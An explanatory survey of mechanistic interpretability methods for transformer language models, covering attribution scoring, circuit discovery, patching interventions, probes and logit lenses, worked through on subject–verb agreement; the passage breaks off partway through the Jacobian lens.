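# Attribution, discovery and intervention: three families of mechanistic interpretability methods and how to choose among them

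## What do attribution, discovery and intervention each ask?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its input into its output. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside the network but doesn't explain what any of them is for, so an engineer can inspect every number and still not know why a language model gave one answer rather than another. Testing the model's answers doesn't show how it computes them either, because two models can compute identical answers in different ways. Researchers therefore record the network's intermediate values, look for structure in them, and change them to see what effect this has.

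The work is older than today's chatbots. In a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it back to Geoffrey Hinton's studies of learned representations in the 1980s. The "Circuits" programme of 2020 gave it much of its present vocabulary, and research on language models followed. By now there are dozens of methods. One way to sort them is by the question a researcher wants answered:

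- Attribution: which parts of the model produced this output?
- Discovery: what features and circuits does the model contain?
- Intervention: what happens when someone changes a part?

All three need some idea of what the parts are.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer makes two additions to the stream x, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP (multilayer perceptron):

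x′ = x + Attn(x)

new x = x′ + MLP(x′)

Layers only ever add. The vector at the end is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers contributed on the way, which is why it makes sense to ask what one part contributed. (The equations leave out a normalisation step. On a fixed input it does little more than rescale the vector.)

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector from every position up to that point, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to take a weighted sum of the value vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, passes each entry through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length.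 The entries of the longer vector are the neurons.

A component is a part of a model that a researcher can study separately, such as a head, an MLP or a neuron. A component's activation is the vector of numbers it computes on a given input. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies Pythia-1B, a small open model with 16 layers. Each layer has 8 heads and 8,192 neurons, for a total of 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons. The residual stream has 2,048 numbers per position.

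After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix to get a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### Features, superposition and circuits

Engineers design a model's components, and researchers describe what the model learns in training in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that the model represents internally, such as a noun being plural. A feature often corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the dot product of an activation with that direction roughly measures how strongly the property is present. However, researchers have found some features that no single direction captures.

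Many neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than standing for one feature. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A model can use those directions to represent more features, with a little interference between them. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with mixed meanings can arise even when the features do not outnumber the neurons.

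A circuit is a set of components or features, with the connections between them, that together carry out a behaviour. Formally, it is a subgraph of the model's full computational graph. A circuit can be any size, but one that covered half the model would explain very little, so researchers look for small ones.

### The nurse and the nurses

English wants "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Nearly every language model gets this right, the rule is known, and the two prompts differ in a single word. They form a prompt pair: an original and a counterfactual that differ only in what the behaviour depends on. The behaviour itself needs to become one number, the behaviour metric, and here the natural choice is

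F = logit(is) − logit(are).

F should be positive after "The nurse" and negative after "The nurses". F also equals log p(is) − log p(are), because the softmax denominators cancel when the log probabilities are subtracted. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used that form, with the sign reversed, for "The teacher" and "The teachers" in *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

F is a difference between logits, rather than the logit of "is" alone, because a component that raised the logits of all verbs equally would not affect the choice between them. Such a component leaves F unchanged. The choice of F partly determines what a study finds. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) studied verb agreement in 29 languages with two kinds of metric, one measuring the rise in the logit of the correct form alone and the other measuring the contrast between the two competing forms.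 Among languages that inflect their verbs, the important heads matched more closely and more consistently under the contrast.

With F in hand, the effect of changing a part has a simple definition. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write it as

ΔF(o) = F(do(o ← õ)) − F(o).

Here o is the part's activation, õ is a replacement for it, and F(o) is the metric in the untouched run. The "do" notation comes from causal inference and means that the researcher sets the activation to õ and lets the rest of the model run from there. The operation is called patching if õ comes from the run on the other prompt, and ablation if õ is zero, an average or some other neutral value.

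Suppose F is +4 on "The nurse" and −4 on "The nurses" (the numbers are invented). A researcher copies one head's output from the plural run into the singular run, and F falls to +1, an effect of −3. Changing the noun itself would have moved F by −8, so this head reproduces three eighths of the change. Ablating the same head could well give a different figure, because an effect always depends on the replacement as well as the part replaced, and ablation would use an average activation instead of the plural one.

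### Three questions about one behaviour

| Family | Question | What it takes in | What it gives back | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Which parts produced this output? | A prompt or prompt pair, and F | A score for each input, component or feature | This part contributed roughly this much to F on these prompts |
| Discovery | What features and circuits does the model contain? | Activations from many prompts, or scores for many parts | A set of features, or a graph of connected parts | The activations carry this property, or these parts are a candidate mechanism |
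| Intervention | What happens when someone changes a part? | A chosen part, a replacement value, and F | The change in F | This change to this part moves F by this much |

The last column matters most because it is easy to mistake one claim for a stronger one. If changing a part changes F, the part can influence the behaviour, but this does not show that anyone has identified the mechanism, which Barez and colleagues treat as a much stronger claim.

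Yao and colleagues asked all three questions about Pythia-1B. Their main sentences were a little longer than "The nurse" because a phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in "The key to the cabinet". The model therefore has to detect whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the position where it predicts the verb, and favour the matching form.

They began with attribution. They scored every MLP neuron at the relevant positions, using the neuron's activation and the gradient of F with respect to that activation, and ranked the neurons by score. They treated the ranking only as a "hypothesis generator", which seems right because a high score doesn't show what the neuron responds to or whether F would change without it.

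They assembled 21 candidates from the top of that ranking and a few neurons found in an earlier analysis, then pruned three. This left a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, head 7 of layer 13. Ten of the neurons sit at the subject, before the head, and eight sit at the final position, after it. This step is discovery, and it revealed things that a list of scores would not have shown. The ten early neurons fire strongly on plural nouns but about as weakly on singular nouns as on words that are not nouns, so this part of the model seems to represent singular as the absence of plural. Some of the eight later neurons push towards the correct verb and others push against it.

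The researchers then intervened on the circuit, using held-out sentences. The untouched model favoured the correct verb by 3.48 on average, in units of F with the correct verb counted as positive. When they set the whole circuit to its average activation, the figure dropped to 0.76, a loss of 78%. This drop measures necessity, the extent to which the behaviour disappears when a part loses its natural value. When they patched in the circuit's activations from the counterfactual sentence, the preference reversed to −2.29, which is 83% of the way from 3.48 to −3.48, the value that changing the noun itself would have produced. This shift measures sufficiency, the extent to which a part's natural value reproduces the behaviour in another run. Patching the head together with all the neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons as in the circuit, reached only 88%.

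Those figures are high for 18 neurons, but the circuit is not the whole mechanism. A second head, in layer 15, also carries some of the signal. The researchers left out the first layer's MLP at the subject because ablating it badly damages the model in general. They also made several choices by hand. On sentences with nothing between subject and verb, such as "The nurse", necessity fell to 67% and sufficiency to 78%. Yao and colleagues put this down to the sentences' different structure. In "The nurse" the noun is already the last token, so the model does not have to move its grammatical number to a later position.

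The size of a circuit also depends on what counts as a part and how one tests it. Marks and colleagues studied agreement in the much smaller Pythia-70M, using features instead of neurons. The features came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, but when the nodes were neurons, it took about 1,500 to explain half. The 18-neuron circuit was tested differently. Yao and colleagues changed the circuit and left the rest of the model alone, whereas Marks and colleagues kept the circuit and set everything outside it to its average. The second test is much harder for a few neurons to pass. The difference between the models may matter too.

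Agreement is an easy case because the behaviour takes only one token. According to Barez and colleagues, most circuit methods explain the choice of one particular token, and behaviours that unfold over many tokens remain difficult.

### One tool, several questions

The three families classify questions, and a single tool can help answer more than one kind. Patching is the clearest example. It is mechanically an intervention, because it changes the model while it runs, but researchers very often use it to assign responsibility. Gidi and colleagues patched the heads of each model one at a time and recorded how far each patch restored the preference for the correct verb form. This produced a map with one number per head, which is an attribution result, and they then compared the maps across languages.

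*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) treats this use of intervention as a measurement problem. It uses the linear model y = Ax + w, where each row of A records one intervention, y holds the measured changes in output, x is the unknown map of contributions, and w is whatever a linear prediction misses. On this view, each patch is a measurement, and the researcher chooses patches whose results will help determine x.

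Attribution can also be used for discovery. Marks and colleagues estimated the effect of every feature and every connection between features, discarded those below a threshold, and kept the rest as their circuit, which they then checked with ablation. The estimates were attribution scores, but the search belongs to discovery because it produced a structure.

When a researcher scores a head by patching it, the attribution score and the result of the intervention are the same number, ΔF, used for different purposes. In attribution, ΔF ranks the head against all the others on the prompts at hand. In a test, the researcher names the head and predicts the effect of patching it beforehand, then measures ΔF, ideally on fresh prompts, and the result may show that the prediction was wrong. A top-ranked head has not yet passed such a test, because some head had to rank first.

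### Other ways to divide the field

There is no standard way to divide these methods, and researchers classify activation patching differently. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, puts it under circuit discovery and uses a separate category, causal intervention, for techniques such as steering. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations as it runs. Zhang and colleagues put patching under causal attribution. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), a study of a video model, uses only two categories, observation and causal intervention, and puts SAEs under observation.

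*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) sorts methods into four groups that follow the order of an investigation. Representation visualization observes activations without altering them. Representation disentanglement splits them into cleaner features, causal intervention tests those features, and circuit tracking connects the ones that pass. The first, second and fourth groups correspond roughly to discovery. Attribution has no group of its own, so one idea appears in two groups. Attribution patching, a fast gradient estimate of the effect of patching, counts as causal intervention, while the same estimate applied to connections counts as circuit tracking.

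*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods into eleven families for a different purpose. It describes a system of AI agents that plans and runs interpretability experiments by itself, and the families are the catalogue from which the system picks a method. They are therefore narrow, and each comes with notes on its strengths and limits. One family is probing, which trains small classifiers to read a labelled property from activations, and another is learning feature dictionaries. Six of the families, including causal attribution and circuit discovery, share their names with the six locating methods in Zhang and colleagues. Such narrow families help someone who already knows what to ask. They are less helpful for judging what a result shows because, for example, steering is in the same family as the methods for finding the directions to steer along.

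Zhang and colleagues divide the work by stages of practical use: locating the responsible parts, steering them, and improving the model. Locating includes attribution and much of discovery, and improving covers applications such as safety or efficiency. Intervention is split between the first two stages. Patching and ablation, which test whether a part matters, count as locating, while changes meant to produce a wanted behaviour count as steering. The two are worth separating because a part can matter to a behaviour and still be a poor means of controlling it. In the agreement circuit, a researcher who can flip "is" to "are" by patching 18 neurons and a head has learned which parts carry the noun's number, but has not yet shown that the same parts would give reliable control over the verb in ordinary text.

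## How does attribution score the parts that produced an output?

Patching a part and measuring the change in F gives the part's exact effect, but each part needs its own run of the model. This is practical for the 128 heads of Pythia-1B but quickly becomes impractical for neurons. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Most attribution methods therefore estimate the patching effects of all parts at once, and they differ in what their estimates leave out.

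### Direct logit attribution

The simplest score needs one ordinary run and some arithmetic. Layers only ever add to the residual stream, so the final vector at the last position is

x_final = x₀ + Σ o_c

where x₀ is the starting vector and o_c is whatever component c, a head or an MLP, wrote at that position. A token's logit is the dot product of x_final with that token's column of the output matrix. Let d be the column for "is" minus the column for "are". Then

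F = x_final · d = x₀ · d + Σ (o_c · d)

Each term o_c · d is the amount component c contributed directly to the preference for "is". If F is +4 and a late head's term is 1.5, the head contributed 1.5 of the 4. The normalisation step before the output matrix complicates this a little, because it divides the vector by a number that depends on the whole vector. Researchers divide every term by the number used in that run, so the terms add up to F again, apart from any constant biases.

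Zhang and colleagues' survey describes a well-known use of this idea to study indirect object identification (IOI), which has become a standard test case. Given "When Mary and John went to the bar, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Researchers projected each head's output onto the vocabulary and found "name mover" heads, which raise the correct name's score, and "negative name mover" heads, which lower it.

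The sum leaves out a component's effects through other components. Ten of the 18 neurons in Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit act at the subject. In "The key to the cabinet", they write to the residual stream at "key", but the model predicts the verb from the separate residual stream vector at "cabinet", so direct logit attribution gives all ten a score of exactly zero. The score can also overstate a component's importance. Kramár and colleagues note that later components can compensate for a change in an earlier one, so a component with a large direct contribution may matter much less to the output.

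A component can also get a high score without carrying any information about the noun, if it pushes equally hard towards "is" after "The nurse" and after "The nurses". Subtracting its score on one prompt from its score on the other removes this shared contribution.

### From gradients to attribution patching

The gradient ∂F/∂o covers the indirect routes. It gives the change in F per unit of change in each entry of o, with all the later layers responding, and backpropagation computes it for every component in a single backward pass. A gradient is only a rate, though. Multiplying it by the activation turns it into an amount:

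score(o) = o · ∂F/∂o

Setting o to zero changes it by −o, so this score, gradient times activation, estimates how much removing the component would lower F. The last MLP has no later layers to act through, so with the normalisation held fixed, its gradient is d and its score is the same as in direct logit attribution.

Zero is an odd thing to compare with, since a component may never output zero in normal use. Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, uses the counterfactual activation õ instead:

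ΔF ≈ (õ − o) · ∂F/∂o

Scoring every component on one prompt pair takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components. We first run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store every õ, then run it on the original prompt and store every o. A backward pass from F on the original prompt gives the gradients, and we then compute one dot product per component.

Suppose the head from the earlier example, whose exact patching effect was −3, has an output with only two entries. The output is (2, 1) after "The nurse" and (−1, 1) after "The nurses", and the gradient is (0.9, 0.3). The difference between the outputs is (−3, 0), so the estimate is 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7. Gradient times activation would give 2.1, of which 0.3 comes from an entry that is the same in both runs.

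Researchers usually average each part's scores over many prompt pairs, and they have to decide whether to keep the signs. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value on each pair before averaging, so that a part's positive effects on some prompts don't cancel its negative effects on others and drop it from the ranking. However, the average then no longer shows whether the part's effect is positive or negative.

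### Saturation and integrated gradients

Attribution patching treats the rest of the network as a straight line, and this can fail completely. Consider a part whose activation is a single number a, with

F(a) = min(a, 1)

Suppose a is 3 in the original run and 0 in the counterfactual. Patching takes F from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the function is flat at a = 3, so the gradient there is 0 and the estimate is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. A part that accounts for the whole behaviour therefore gets a score of 0. Swapping the two prompts leads to an overestimate instead. The gradient at a = 0 is 1, so the estimate is 3 × 1 = 3, while the true effect is 1.

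Transformers contain many functions with flat regions, such as the softmax in an attention head. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change to the query hardly moves the weight, although a large change might move all of it. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found that many of the important parts that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys, the vectors that feed this softmax.

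Integrated gradients deals with flat regions by averaging the gradient along the path from the counterfactual value to the original one. For a single activation,

IG = (o − õ) · (average of ∂F/∂o along the straight line from õ to o)

On the path from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest. The average gradient is 1/3, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which equals F(3) − F(0). The sign is positive because integrated gradients measures the step from counterfactual to original, whereas patching goes the other way. The scores of an activation's entries always add up to the full difference in F between the two ends of the path, a property called completeness.

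In practice, researchers evaluate the gradient at a few points. With ten evenly spaced points (0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3), three fall on the slope and the score is 0.9. With five points, only one falls on the slope and the score is 0.6. With a single point, at a = 3, the score is back to 0, because one-step integrated gradients is the same as attribution patching with the sign reversed. This equivalence follows from the formulas for the two methods in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026).

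Integrating along a separate path for every component takes a lot of compute. In one recent experiment, doing this for 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer exactly. The usual shortcut moves the whole model from the counterfactual input to the original in a few steps and collects every component's gradient at each step. This takes little compute, but all the other components also change along the path, so completeness no longer guarantees that a component's score equals the effect of patching that component alone.

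A complete attribution method can also fail to predict how a model responds to local changes. Arora and colleagues cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that such a method, if it is also linear, can do no better than random guessing at this task. For example, the saturated part's integrated-gradients score is correctly 1, but lowering a from 3 to 2.5 doesn't change F.

### Repairing the approximation

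Kramár and colleagues identified two causes for parts going missing from the ranking, saturation and cancellation. In a case of cancellation, a part might raise F by 2.0 directly and lower it by 1.8 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by only 10%, the estimate is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true effect.

Their method, AtP*, has a fix for each problem. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention softmax with the patched vector, then multiplies the change in the attention weights by the gradient of F with respect to those weights. The straight-line approximation then begins after the softmax instead of before it. This takes less than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys. For cancellation, it goes through the layers one at a time, blocks the gradient flowing back through that layer's contribution to the residual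 stream, and recomputes all the scores. If the opposing effect ran through the blocked layer, it drops out of that estimate. The final score is a scaled average of the absolute values of these estimates, and this procedure takes one additional backward pass per layer.

On a prompt that asked Pythia-12B to name the country of a given city, most of the improvement for attention parts came from the softmax fix. Blocking gradients greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that attribution patching had underrated most. Blocking helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, and Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for neurons in that setting. They tested how quickly each method found the most important parts in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, but did not measure how close the scores were to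 the true effect sizes.

Relevance patching, from Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keeps the formula of attribution patching and replaces the gradient with a different coefficient ρ:

ΔF ≈ (õ − o) · ρ

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining image classifiers and other networks. The technique starts with F at the output and distributes it backwards layer by layer, under rules meant to preserve the total. Most of these rules amount to treating a quantity that varies with the input as a constant, such as the divisor in a normalisation step. For the activation function GELU, which multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x), the rule holds Φ(x) at its current value and lets only x vary.

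The same trick works on the saturation example if we write min(a, 1) as a times the ratio min(a, 1)/a. At a = 3 the ratio is 1/3, and freezing it there gives an estimate of (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1, which is correct, but only because the replacement value was 0. If the replacement value were 2, the true change would be 0. The gradient would get this right, but the frozen ratio would give −1/3. Relevance patching therefore replaces one approximation with another, and which is better in a real model is an empirical question.

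Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested relevance patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models, scoring the residual stream and the outputs of attention and MLP layers. The table gives the correlation with exact patching to two decimals, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
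| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

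Relevance patching correlates better with exact patching than attribution patching does in 23 of the 24 comparisons, often by a very large margin for MLP outputs. For attention outputs, attribution patching is usually already close to exact patching. The Qwen2-7B results are worrying because even the better method correlates only moderately with exact patching on this model, the largest tested. All the comparisons also use a single task. Unlike attribution patching, relevance patching requires someone to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

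A different repair adds the next term of the Taylor series. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) write the error of attribution patching as ½ δᵀHδ plus a smaller remainder, where δ = õ − o and H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. They compute the first term with an extra backward pass for each component. They also found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). If this holds generally, a method that corrects only the nearest nonlinearity will miss most of the error. The second-order term doesn't help at a = 3 in the saturation example, because the second derivative is also zero there. Zhang and Wang also offer a version that splits the path into several steps, which helps for the same reason that integrated gradients does.

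### How closely the scores track exact patching

The newest comparison, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026), scored all 14,336 MLP neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B, then patched them all exactly to measure the error in the scores. The figures below are the total error as a share of the total effect.

| Method | IOI | Factual recall | Subject–verb agreement |
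|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47% | 1.83% | 1.40% |
| Then exact patching of the largest scores | 1.29% | 1.72% | 0.91% |
| AtP* ranking, then exact patching of the largest | 1.29% | 1.72% | 0.90% |
| Integrated gradients on 256 neurons (8 points) | 1.31% | 1.76% | 0.92% |
| Second-order correction on 256 neurons | 1.32% | 1.76% | 1.03% |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 1.23% | 0.72% |

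The paper also proposes its own method, Guided-AP, which relies on many neurons' errors having the same sign on a given prompt. It patches 64 neurons drawn evenly from across the ranking, takes the median error, and shifts all the unmeasured scores by that amount. It uses the remaining 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest scores. AtP* adds almost nothing here, but this is a weak test of it, because neurons have no queries or keys, so its softmax fix never applies.

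The first row is surprising because plain attribution patching was already within 2% for single neurons. Once researchers ran exact patching on the neurons with the largest scores, they recovered the ten most important neurons almost perfectly, with or without Guided-AP's shift. Plain attribution patching with this follow-up is probably enough for anyone who only wants to know which neurons to look at.

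Attribution patching is much less accurate for attention heads. Zhang and Wang measured its error on the five most important components in 14 combinations of model and task, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The error ranged from 7% to 69%. On IOI in GPT-2, it was 18%, and ten-step integrated gradients reduced it to 3.3%. One GPT-2 head that helps detect repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

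On factual recall in Gemma-2-9B, the model in the table above, attribution patching had an error of 61%. Some of the gap between 61% and 1.83% must come from the different measures, and some from the parts, since replacing a head's whole output is a larger change than replacing one neuron. The factual-recall results also look odd in themselves, because integrated gradients along a head's own path should, by completeness, approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. In Gemma-2-2B, its error stalled at 40.57%, and the error of the five-step second-order method stalled at 40.66%. The two methods' errors were also close in Pythia-410M (63.91% and 64.41%) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (31.95% and 32.06%). When two different approximations give nearly the same error, both have probably converged, and curvature is unlikely to explain their remaining difference from the patching result, so these rows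 are a poor basis for choosing between methods.

The size and type of the part seem to matter more than the choice of repair. Kramár and colleagues expected gradient methods to do best on small parts, for which the rest of the network is closer to linear. Later results fit this expectation, with errors that are tiny for neurons, larger for heads, and sometimes large enough to make the estimates useless for whole MLP layers. Arora and colleagues found the same division on a public benchmark, where the weaker gradient methods largely agreed with the stronger methods about heads but disagreed about MLP blocks. The stronger methods included exact patching and a close relative of relevance patching. None of these studies compared AtP* directly with relevance patching, so it remains unclear which is the better repair.

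Attribution patching can agree well with exact patching in one model and poorly in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) scored the layers of two models that control robots from written instructions. In one, GR00T N1.7, attribution patching and exact patching correlated at 0.946. In the other, π0.5, changing the direction word in an instruction had a negative effect under exact patching, but attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change tested. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a similar failure in small transformers. Once training had converged, attribution patching correlated negatively with the measured effects, and integrated gradients fixed the problem. A plausible reason is saturation of the whole model. A fully trained network can produce its answer with such high confidence that the gradient nearly disappears,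 and the remaining gradient predicts the effects of large changes poorly.

### Scoring the input instead

The same formulas can score input tokens. A researcher takes the gradient of F with respect to each token's starting vector, multiplies by that vector or integrates from a baseline, and sums the entries to get one number per token. On "The key to the cabinet", a high score for "key" and a low one for "cabinet" would suggest that the model is matching the verb to the right noun. These scores are useful for a long prompt when nobody knows which part mattered, but nearly pointless for a prompt pair. If the counterfactual is the baseline, "nurse" is the only token that differs, so it automatically receives the entire score.

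Cirillo and colleagues observe that token-scoring methods also give little insight into how the model builds its representations, because they use the network's gradients without examining its internal activations.

### What a high score supports

A part's score depends on the contrast between the prompts as well as on the part itself. If the prompts had been "The nurse" and "The doctor", both singular, a head that carries the noun's number might have output nearly the same vector for each and scored close to zero, however important it is for agreement.

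False positives are easy to remove, since a researcher can patch the top few dozen parts and discard those that have no effect. Parts that the ranking missed are harder to find, because a brute-force search would mean patching everything. Kramár and colleagues suggest setting the top-ranked parts aside, patching random subsets of the rest, and comparing the average effect of subsets that contain a given part with the average effect of those that don't. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of any remaining part.

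Even perfect scores for single parts would not show how the parts behave together. If two heads do the same job, patching either one alone may change little, and both will then rank low. Zhang, Zheng and Wang warn that a circuit built from accurate individual effects may still be unfaithful. Arora and colleagues' method addresses this by learning the ranking from joint interventions. At each training step, it keeps a random number of the top-ranked parts, partly replaces the others with their counterfactual activations, and adjusts the scores so that the kept parts preserve the behaviour. In September 2026, it led the circuit localization leaderboard on the same benchmark, with an average of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

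Even a learned ranking only lists candidates for one metric and one contrast. We can't tell from a head's score whether the head carries the noun's grammatical number, copies the noun itself or does something else that favours "is".

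## How can one read what an activation contains?

To learn what information a head or a neuron carries, a researcher can record its activations on many prompts and examine the resulting vectors. Some methods look for one property chosen in advance, while others translate a vector into likely words or whole sentences.

### Linear probes

Suppose we want to know whether the residual stream at "cabinet", in "The key to the cabinet", still carries the number of "key". We write a few thousand such sentences, label each one 1 if its subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, run the model, and store the vector h at the last noun after some layer. A linear probe, a small classifier with one weight for each entry of h, then estimates

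p(plural) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ converts any number into a probability. Training adjusts the direction w and the offset b until the probabilities fit the labels, and leaves the model itself alone. The accuracy that counts is on sentences held out from training. The sentences also need balancing, because if plural subjects usually came with plural second nouns ("The keys to the cabinets"), the probe could succeed by reading the wrong noun.

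Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, trained probes to tell AI writing from human writing. For each of six text generators, they ran BERT, an older language model, on 7,500 texts, half of them written by people. For each text, they joined the activations at one special token in all 12 layers into a vector of 9,216 numbers. They split the texts into five parts and tested a probe on each part after training it on the other four. Accuracy ranged from 90.5% to 98.8%, depending on the generator. BERT is older than all six generators, so it can't have learned to detect their writing, but it represents enough about style for a probe to do so.

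### Control tasks and amnesic probing

A probe's high accuracy shows that information about a property can be recovered from the activation, but not that the model uses that information, which may be left over from earlier processing. Barez and colleagues add that the probe may have found something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech, and that a flexible enough probe can fit noise.

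Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, estimate how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its capacity to memorise. For agreement, we could assign each noun a label by coin toss, keep that label in every sentence, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can only learn them by memorising which noun has which label.

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

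Suppose a probe scores 97% on grammatical number and 90% on the coin-toss labels (the numbers are invented). Its selectivity is only 7 points, so it may have memorised which nouns are plural. If it scored 55% on the coin-toss labels, memorising would explain much less of its score on grammatical number.

Simple probes are safer because a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to a chosen causal model, according to a 2025 result cited by Barez and colleagues. They recommend training the same probe on random representations as a baseline, and treating a property with caution if only a nonlinear probe can find it.

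None of this tests whether the model uses the information. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021, was an early reply to that criticism. It removes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

h̃ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

If h is (3, 1) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then w has length 1 and h · w is 2.6. The new activation h̃ is (3 − 1.56, 1 − 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08), and its dot product with w is zero. The same removal makes the dot product zero for every sentence, so the probe now gives the same answer for all of them. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so researchers can repeat the fitting and removal several times. They then run the rest of the model from h̃ and measure its behaviour. If the preference for the correct verb drops sharply, the model was using something they removed.

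The model may have been using something other than grammatical number, because the removal can damage other information that shares the direction. If the preference survives, the model may still use grammatical number from another copy. Blicharz and Grunwald found this kind of redundancy. They took the activation values they had identified as most useful for detection, fewer than 100 of the 9,216, and set them to their averages, and the full probe lost little accuracy.

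Researchers disagree about whether probing alone counts as mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues say that it generally doesn't, because a correlation between activations and labels doesn't explain the computation. They would use probes to suggest hypotheses for causal tests. Others use the term more broadly. Wang and colleagues include probing in their catalogue. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, put probes first in their review of mechanistic methods and remark that the meaning of "mechanistic" has broadened from causal analysis to almost any work with a model's internals.

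There is a reasonable case for calling probing "mechanistic". It investigates where and in what form a model represents a property, which the model's answers alone can't reveal, and it can supply the candidate direction that a causal test needs. However, Huang and colleagues themselves define the field by faithful explanation of structure and computation, and a probe's accuracy hardly meets that standard. The disagreement seems to be mostly about the label, and it matters chiefly when readers take "mechanistic" to mean that someone has tested a cause.

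### The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

Lenses need no labels, because they read an activation in terms of the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the model's output matrix W_U to the residual stream at an intermediate layer:

logits = W_U h

The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. On "The key to the cabinet", the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are" at a given layer is, apart from normalisation, the sum of the direct contributions from the layers so far. The lens therefore shows at which layer the preference for "is" appears. It works best in late layers. Earlier layers often arrange information in a way that doesn't match the output matrix, which makes the top words hard to interpret.

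The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer:

logits = W_U (A h + c)

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector c to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. This makes earlier layers more readable, but it also pushes the lens toward predicting the final answer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens tends to miss unspoken intermediate steps and that even the plain logit lens was more useful for studying them.

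Their own method, the Jacobian lens, takes its correction from the model's derivatives. A small change to the stream h at position t changes the final-layer vector at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that gives the size of those changes. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

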